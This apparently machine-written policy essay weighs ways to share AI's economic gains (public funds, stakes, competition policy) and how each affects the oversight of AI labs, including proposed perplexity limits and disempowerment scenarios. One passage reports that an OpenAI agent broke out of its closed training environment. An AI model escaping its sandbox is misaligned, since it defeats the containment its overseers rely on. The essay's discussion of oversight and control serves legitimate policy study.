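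Norway's fund held about $2 trillion in 2025, or more than $350,000 for each Norwegian. Oil companies pay a 78% tax on production profits in Norway. This has not driven them away, partly because they can't move the oil. Most of that tax works like the cash-flow tax described above, so the state also carries most of the cost of new investment. The government spends some of the fund's returns through its ordinary budget and pays no dividend to citizens. Since 2017, a guideline has limited withdrawals to about 3% of the fund a year on average.

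Norway's fund invests only abroad, so Norwegian companies cannot lobby it to buy their shares. An American fund holding shares in American AI companies would not have that protection. Parliament could drop the 3% guideline at any time, so the fund depends on the parties continuing to agree on the guideline. In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, Cameron (2026) objects that AI companies differ from the industries behind these funds. Norway's oil already existed, and the state owned it before any company drilled. Sanders replies that the public has a similar claim on AI because the labs trained their models on its writing, art and code.

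The United States has been buying company shares without such a fund. In August 2025 the government turned $8.9 billion of grants promised to the chipmaker Intel into a 10% stake at $20.47 a share, with no seat on the board. At Intel's later share price of around $120, as given in the blog post *Wind of Change*, the government's gain is about $43 billion, or $160 per adult. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, also mentions a stake in IBM, and Bearer-Friend and Polcz count stakes in more than twenty companies during Donald Trump's second term.

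These deals have made money, at least in Intel's case, but little protects them from interest groups. Officials negotiate them one company at a time, and no law gives citizens a share of the proceeds. Stanford, in *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies’ Riches*, criticizes most proposals for likewise leaving the shares with the government. A company that offers a stake may also expect something in return.

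The Sanders bill has more safeguards. A commission of seven, with no more than four from one party, would manage the fund and publish its votes every quarter. Its members could not own shares in the companies or have worked for them in the previous two years. However, the president would choose them from lists drawn up by party leaders in Congress, so companies could lobby those leaders for friendly commissioners. According to Roll Call (2026), the bill was unlikely to pass under a Republican Congress. It will lapse in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, but a new version would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

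### Public computing and services

Governments can also provide AI directly. California's AI safety law, SB 53, set up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Universities and start-ups have good reason to support such projects, and so does Nvidia, which keeps about two thirds of its sales as operating profit. While chips are scarce, a public cluster leaves fewer for everyone else. It would therefore be better value once supply has caught up, unless it is meant for researchers who could not otherwise afford computing.

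AI could also make existing public services, such as issuing building permits, cheaper to provide. A permit office has no competitors, so the savings may not reach the public. A contractor with the only approved system could keep most of them. Open bidding and running open-weight models on the government's own machines both limit this. Contractors would lobby for long exclusive contracts, and staff unions might ask for a human signature on each permit.

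### Competition policy

Competition policy collects no money but can give customers more than a public stake does. If the public owned half of the sole supplier in the lease example, it would receive $40 million a year on top of the $10 million that clients gain. With free entry, clients would gain $90 million.

Public ownership can also weaken the government's incentive to promote competition. If a fund owns half of every lab, it gains nothing when one lab takes a customer from another, and it loses when the price falls. The Sanders bill would forbid the commission from using its votes to coordinate rivals, but the government as a whole would still earn more from a profitable industry than from one with low prices.

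The practical tools include blocking mergers, making it easier for customers to switch suppliers, and capping prices. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, a price cap that restores competition leaves the workers who build AI better off than a partial tax on monopoly profit does. But the paper's model leaves out the fixed cost of training, which a real lab could not recover under such a cap. Rules that make switching easier avoid that problem. Application firms and large business customers, who are easier to organise than households, would support these rules, while dominant suppliers would oppose them.

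### Whether to spread AI first

*AI Policy Should Focus on Diffusion, Not Redistribution*, an essay in the free-market Manhattan Institute's City Journal, argues that policy should get AI into wide use before redistributing the gains, because a country can't share gains it has not made. On this view, shortages of energy, data centres and investment hold back growth, and new taxes and labour rules would make them worse. The essay cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that generative AI could raise world output by about 7% over a decade.

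In a second essay, City Journal argues that spreading AI is itself a way to share its gains. In the largest field study it cites, customer-support workers with an AI assistant resolved 14% more problems an hour, and the least experienced resolved 34% more. The study is good evidence that AI helps less experienced workers do more, but it doesn't show that their pay rose. The employer may have kept the savings.

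A tax that raises the public's share of AI's gains can still leave the public worse off if it slows those gains. Suppose the gains grow by 20% a year and the public gets half of them through lower prices, and a tax raises that share to 60%. If the tax delays every gain by one year, the public gets the same amount each year as it would have without the tax. If it permanently cuts growth from 20% to 18%, the public is ahead for about ten years and behind after that. If it doesn't affect growth, the public is ahead throughout.

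The objection is convincing against a tax on every business use of AI, but much weaker against a tax on rent. Licensing reform serves both aims without any tax, since dropping a review requirement that catches no mistakes lowers prices and makes AI easier to use. Waiting makes a tax harder to pass, because AI companies' political power grows with their size and ordinary people who buy their shares at a high price will join the opposition. A fund that collected small contributions early would avoid much of that opposition, even if it paid out little at first.

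Sharing the gains may also speed up the spread of AI. City Journal reports that New York's legislature passed a one-year halt on permits for large data centres in June 2026 and that dozens of local governments have adopted their own. It proposes showing communities a "tangible local benefit". A tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on a 100-megawatt data centre running at full power all year would raise $8.8 million. In a town with 10,000 adults, that is about $880 each, close to what Alaskans received in 2025. The computing equipment in such a centre would cost about $3.8 billion at the price of Nvidia's latest system, so the tax would hardly affect the decision to build. It would also give residents a reason to support the project at the permit hearing.

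## How each outcome would affect power and the oversight of AI

The electricity tax gives a town a reason to welcome a data centre and to keep it running. If inspectors later found that a company was testing a dangerous model there, closing the site would cost the town $8.8 million a year. The way a country divides the gains from AI therefore affects who can supervise AI.

Oversight here means the rules, tests and inspections meant to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, such as helping someone attack a power grid or acting against their operators' instructions. People who want or oppose a rule need money to make their case, information about the risk, and votes to offer politicians. The table shows who would have these under four ways of dividing the gains. In 2026 the gains were divided in a mixture of these ways, so each row describes a direction politics could lean.

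| Who keeps most of the gain | Money for politics | Information about risks | Votes | Rules that become likelier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few AI companies and suppliers | Plenty, in few hands | Mostly inside the labs | Few | Audits and inspections, on terms the labs help to write |
| Many new companies | Thinly spread | Scattered, much of it never collected | Some, in most districts | Liability, with exemptions for small firms |
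| Professions and established firms | Plenty, in old associations | Good on mistakes at work, poor on new dangers | Many | Human signatures and limits on use |
| The public, through the state | In the treasury | Whatever the state demands to see | Everyone's | Whatever voters want, unless it costs the budget too much |

### If a few AI companies and suppliers keep the gains

If labs and chip companies kept all of the $540 billion a year in the earlier example and spent 0.1% of it on politics, they would be spending $540 million a year, three times what AI donors gave before the 2026 elections.

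A regulator would still have some advantages. With a staff of only 50, it could put ten inspectors inside each of five labs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan for a voluntary version of this, in which evaluators from several outside organisations would work inside Anthropic with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. The company has also published figures on the share of its AI research that AI does, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its compute.

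A rich lab can also afford to wait. If a safety problem delays a model by three months, a lab with $20 billion in the bank loses some sales, but a lab that needs the revenue to pay next month's cloud bill may release the model anyway.

Outside inspectors may see evidence at an AI lab that the public never does. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable motive, and METR was allowed to say that evidence had been redacted. But METR thought much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers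 have to trust the judgement of the few people who saw it. A government agency with legal powers could see all the evidence and keep it secret, although its staff might favour the labs if they hoped to work there later.

Concentration also makes it more disruptive to stop a dangerous model. If three labs of equal size served the whole economy, suspending one would interrupt a third of all AI work, including work in hospitals and banks. With ten labs, it would interrupt a tenth, which the others could take over more easily. Even without lobbying, officials would hesitate to suspend one of only three labs, and they would hesitate more as the industry grew, as in Callander's race between regulators and AI companies.

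### Who controls Anthropic

When a few companies hold the gains, it matters who controls them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes the voting structure in Anthropic's October 2026 filing for its stock-market listing. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on almost everything shareholders decide. The ordinary shares that the public can buy carry the other 49.9%, however many there are, and business partners such as Amazon and Google mostly hold shares without votes.

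Another single share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees use it to elect a majority of the board. Neither special share entitles its holder to any profit. In October the trust had one empty seat, and its four trustees were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist who advises the government.

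The founders' financial stake is much smaller than their voting power. The seven founders each own about 240 million ordinary shares, together roughly 10% of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would leave them with about 2% in total. If holding back a risky model for six months then cost shareholders $10 billion, the founders would lose about $200 million and other owners would lose the rest, but no investor could outvote the founders to force a release.

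The structure therefore protects the company's decisions from shareholder pressure, whether they are cautious or reckless. The main internal check is the trust, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule it if employees vote with them. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, also thinks the trustees look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Their role will grow if the founders leave, because the founders' special share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Public shareholders gain influence only if the founders cannot reach a majority on a vote. The special share's votes are then cast in the same proportions as the public's.

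Control over shareholders does not remove pressure from rivals. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic plans to use AI to improve its own AI, expects to lose to competitors if it doesn't, and will not slow down unless the whole industry does. Investors without votes also have some influence, because Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares and may need to sell more of them. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) describes a company that will ask investors for patience in its first years on the market while it burns billions. If investors lose patience, the founders will keep their votes but pay more for capital.

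### The proposal to limit capability

OpenAI's leaders have proposed a way to deal with pressure from rivals. On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, called for industry-wide limits on AI models (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want labs to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each threshold only after showing that they have enough safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the proposal does not say where the first limit would be, who would check that labs complied or what would happen to a lab that did not.

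The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict each next piece of text, or token. If the model gave the correct token a probability of p, its penalty is −ln p. The average penalty over N tokens is the pretraining loss, and

perplexity = e^loss, where loss = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ.

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7. Under the proposal, labs would agree not to cross a limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone.

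Loss per token depends on how each lab splits text into tokens (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Suppose two models predict a page equally well, each with a total loss of 350. One lab divides the page into 500 tokens, so its loss is 0.7 per token. The other divides it into 700 and gets 0.5. A limit of 0.6 per token would stop only the second lab. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit that ignored this difference would restrict Anthropic first. Measuring loss per word would fix this, provided the labs also agreed on a set of test texts.

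A harder problem is that models also improve after pretraining. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards a model for good answers.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied to the proposal on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit: loss misses much of what makes models capable, labs can game it, and limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

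Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give a playful example of how a perplexity limit could be gamed, with an extremely capable model built without the letter "Z". Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so it could comply with the limit. Larsen and colleagues, who forecast AI progress and want it to slow down, still think a simple limit would be good, though not as good as other ways of slowing development.

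As a safeguard, a shared limit addresses a free-rider problem among the labs. Suppose a joint pause would save each of two labs $1 billion in expected losses from accidents and cost each $400 million in delayed sales, so both would gain. If one lab paused alone, its customers would move to the other, and the pause might cost it $2 billion, so neither would go first. In September an OpenAI agent broke out of the closed environment where the company was training it, and OpenAI stopped work on its strongest models for a while. Constantin reports that OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI is not a neutral source on this, but the cost is plausible because many customers already move work between labs.

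The same limit could also protect leading firms from competition. In the earlier example of the training race, three labs each spent $4 billion a year on training and made no profit. If a limit let all three cut their spending to $2 billion, each would make a profit of $2 billion a year. OpenAI's heavy losses would give it a strong financial reason to welcome a slower race even if nobody there worried about safety.

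Those profits should attract newcomers until the market had the six labs it could support, though long contracts for chips or the cost of proving that safeguards work might keep them out. A newcomer could no longer win customers with a far better model and would have to compete on price and distribution, where Google and Microsoft are strong. If lifting the limit required a new monitoring method that one lab had invented, that lab could pass the limit while its rivals waited.

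However, a fixed limit would also let weaker labs catch up. If a follower is six months behind and the leader has to stop for six months, the lead disappears. A leading lab that wanted only to protect its position would do better to propose a limit on the rate of improvement, because if every lab may improve by the same amount each year, the leader stays ahead. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through Amodei's principles for AI legislation, which include a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, along with risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside the labs. Whether such a speed limit would also keep the labs in the same order depends on its details.

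The same limit can therefore serve both safety and self-interest, as with the bootleggers and Baptists, and Kaplan's objections can be correct and also suit Anthropic. An agreement among rivals to hold back their products could also break competition law, so the labs would probably need a government's approval. That would give outsiders a chance to set terms, such as having an independent body do the measuring, requiring labs to share any monitoring method that the limit depends on, and exempting newcomers whose models are far below it.

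### If many companies share the gains

With a hundred labs of equal size, no single company could threaten a senator or shut down a third of the country's AI by withdrawing its model. Each would also have less to spend on politics and could free-ride on the others' lobbying. But they might still have political influence, because small firms spread across most districts can reach most legislators, as farmers do. A rule that closed 50 local companies would also arouse more sympathy than one that lowered Nvidia's profit.

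The same free-riding would weaken safety. Suppose a serious accident at any lab would frighten customers away from all of them and cost the industry $10 billion. A $20 million test that lowers the chance of such an accident by one percentage point is worth $100 million to the industry. A sole supplier would pay for the test, but a lab with 1% of the market would gain only $1 million from it and skip it. In this example, the test pays for itself only if a lab has at least a fifth of the market.

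Making each lab pay for the harm it causes would help, but a lab worth $50 million cannot pay $1 billion in damages. A legislature could require labs to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to inspect labs before covering them. This works best for common accidents, where insurers have data to set prices, and badly for a rare disaster that would bankrupt the insurers as well.

Monitoring many labs would also cost more in total. If a full audit costs $2 million, auditing five labs costs $10 million and auditing a hundred costs $200 million. Small labs would ask for exemptions like those in California and New York. Auditors would be unable to reach some developers at all, since people can alter open-weight models in private. Callander and Li also find that regulators have more trouble getting information from competitive industries.

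Governments could monitor AI development through cloud computing, the stage of the industry that is still concentrated. A rule could require cloud providers to report large customers, such as those that rent 10,000 chips for three months. But this would miss a small lab that used few chips because it trained its model on a stronger model's answers. It would also make cloud providers gatekeepers, and several of them sell models that compete with their customers'.

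### If professions and established firms keep the gains

Much of the money for stricter AI rules in the 2026 elections came from people who build or fund AI. A profession that kept its income could support such rules with money from outside the industry, and it would have members in every district. Its members would also see mistakes that labs do not. A radiologist who signs off 10,000 AI readings a year can report which kinds of tumour the system misses, and has a reason to read carefully because they could lose their licence.

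Groups like bar associations and drivers' unions care about AI only where it affects their own work. A rule that requires a lawyer's signature on every lease check does nothing about a model that can break into computer networks. Some of the most worrying uses of AI may happen inside AI companies that run unreleased models on their own research. Such use doesn't replace licensed workers outside those companies, so these groups have no reason to ask about it.

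The alliance could also break up if the AI companies made a deal with the profession. Suppose the profession and safety groups together support a bill that contains both a signature rule and yearly audits of large labs. The AI companies could offer to accept the signature rule if the profession stops fighting for the audits. The profession would get its rule, clients would pay for the signatures through higher prices, and the safety groups would have to argue for audits without their largest ally.

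Illinois has passed both kinds of rule. In 2025 it barred AI systems from providing therapy, and in 2026 it required audits of the largest AI developers. This doesn't show that therapists helped to win the audits. Legislators who are suspicious of AI may simply vote for all kinds of AI rules, which would help safety groups whether or not the professions cared about AI safety.

Rules that slow adoption would give regulators more time before the industry became powerful. Regulators would also learn less, because fewer people would be using the systems. If the rules limited use but not research, labs could develop much more capable models while the public had little experience of the earlier ones.

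### If the state takes a large share

A government with a large income from AI could pay for good inspectors, and as a shareholder it could ask for documents that labs now redact. A public stake could also improve its judgement. If releasing a model would earn a lab $10 billion and do $15 billion of expected harm to the public, a private owner who did not have to pay for the harm would release it. A government that owned half the lab would gain $5 billion and see its citizens lose $15 billion, so it would hold the model back. If the harm were $2 billion, it would allow the release. In Olson's terms, the government has an encompassing interest.

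That works only if officials fully account for the harm. Profits reach the budget every year, while the harm may be uncertain, years away or likely to fall on foreigners. Under the Sanders plan, a safety rule that lowered the value of AI shares by 5% would cost the $7 trillion fund $350 billion, as much as it was supposed to pay out in a year. Every citizen who received a cheque could come to oppose the rule.

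Governments have defended important taxpayers even when that meant giving up tax revenue. When the European Commission ruled in 2016 that Apple owed Ireland 13 billion euros in tax, both Apple and Ireland went to court to overturn the decision. Ireland wanted to protect its tax rules and its reputation among multinational companies, which supply much of its revenue. Ireland lost in 2024.

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that the damage could go much further than lenient regulation. They argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and because they can affect who stays in power. If AI does most work more cheaply than people can, the financial reason disappears.

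Suppose a $10 billion school programme eventually raises wages by $50 billion and the state takes a quarter of that in tax. The programme brings in $12.5 billion and pays for itself. If AI does most of the work the pupils would have done, the programme might raise wages by only $20 billion and bring in $5 billion, so it would survive only if voters insisted on it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument beyond money. States also depend on citizens to serve as soldiers, police, judges and officials, and these people can refuse an order or apply a harsh law gently. AI could take over much of this work. Economic and political changes could then reinforce each other, since companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to win policies that let them replace more. This could happen without a coup or a power-seeking AI system. People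 could even become richer while losing influence, which the paper calls relative disempowerment. A generous AI dividend would fit that description if its recipients could no longer affect its size.

Pensioners are a good reason to doubt the strong version of this claim. They pay little tax on wages, and few of them could fight, yet rich democracies spend a large part of their budgets on them because they vote. Drago and Laine's second reason for looking after people can evidently have a large effect without the first. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and soldiers and officials still carry out election results. The disagreement is over whether voting would still influence governments that needed neither people's work nor their cooperation. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, also notes that they assume uninterrupted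 technological progress.

### How well the comparison with oil holds

Both works rely on the example of rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend little on taxing their citizens. The best-known claim about such countries is the resource curse, the idea that they do worse in the long run. Richard Auty coined the term in 1993, and the economist Paul Krugman calls the idea "familiar though controversial".

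In *Natural Resources and Economic Growth*, Havranek, Horvath and Zeynalov (2015) collected 402 estimates of the effect of natural resources on growth from 33 studies. About 40% were negative and statistically significant, 40% were insignificant, and 20% were positive and significant. If resources had no effect anywhere and researchers published every result, only about 5% of the estimates should have been significant, so the spread reflects real differences between countries, differences in method or selective publication. After adjusting for method and selective publication, they found a negligible average effect. Resources were less likely to harm growth where institutions were good, and oil was less harmful than diamonds or precious metals.

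These results weaken the case for a general growth curse but barely affect Drago and Laine's argument, because a country funded by AI could grow very fast while its citizens lost influence. Havranek and colleagues deliberately left out studies of the effect on democracy, a separate question with its own literature.

In 2001 Michael Ross used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997 and found that oil exports went together with authoritarian rule, and not only in the Middle East. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that oil exporters may have differed from other countries before they had any oil. They followed countries over much longer periods and found that governments did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on natural resources. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross answered in 2014 that oil began to obstruct democracy only in the 1970s, when governments took over the industry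 and its profits from foreign companies. If they are right, the danger comes when the state itself collects the profits, as it would with a large public stake in AI.

Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those already fairly democratic did not. On this evidence, oil money helps autocrats stay in power and does much less to bring down established democracies. Norway was a stable democracy with a competent civil service long before it found oil. The United States and most of Europe would also enter a period of AI-driven growth as stable democracies with competent civil services, while China would not.

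Even among autocracies, the source of a state's income does not determine how well people live. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received a little over $8,000 per person a year from resources between 1995 and 2014. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea was still 109. Eibl and Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, argue that rulers spend more on welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine reply that AI would make such threats much weaker, because a state with automated surveillance and drones could see a revolt coming and put it down with fewer soldiers. AI could therefore weaken rulers' incentive to spend on welfare more than oil does.

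AI also differs from oil in a more reassuring way. An oil state can sell its product abroad and ignore its own people's spending, but American AI companies sell much of theirs to American households and to businesses that serve those households, so they need customers with incomes. Drago and Laine expect companies and governments to eventually trade mainly with one another. That is possible if AI replaces nearly all work, but the present economy is far from that point.

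Government accounts would show the shift as it happened. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. The US federal government collects roughly $5 trillion a year. A 25% tax on AI profits would supply 30% of that only if those profits reached $6 trillion a year, about 23 times what Nvidia now earns. Legislators could have an incentive to go easy on AI companies long before that, since they notice the loss of even 1% of revenue.

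A spending rule like Norway's would weaken that incentive. Suppose a regulator halts a model and AI revenue falls by $20 billion. A government that spends the money as it arrives has to find $20 billion that year, which gives the finance minister a reason to want the halt to end quickly. If the revenue goes into a fund and the government spends only 3% of the fund each year, the halt cuts the next budget by $600 million.
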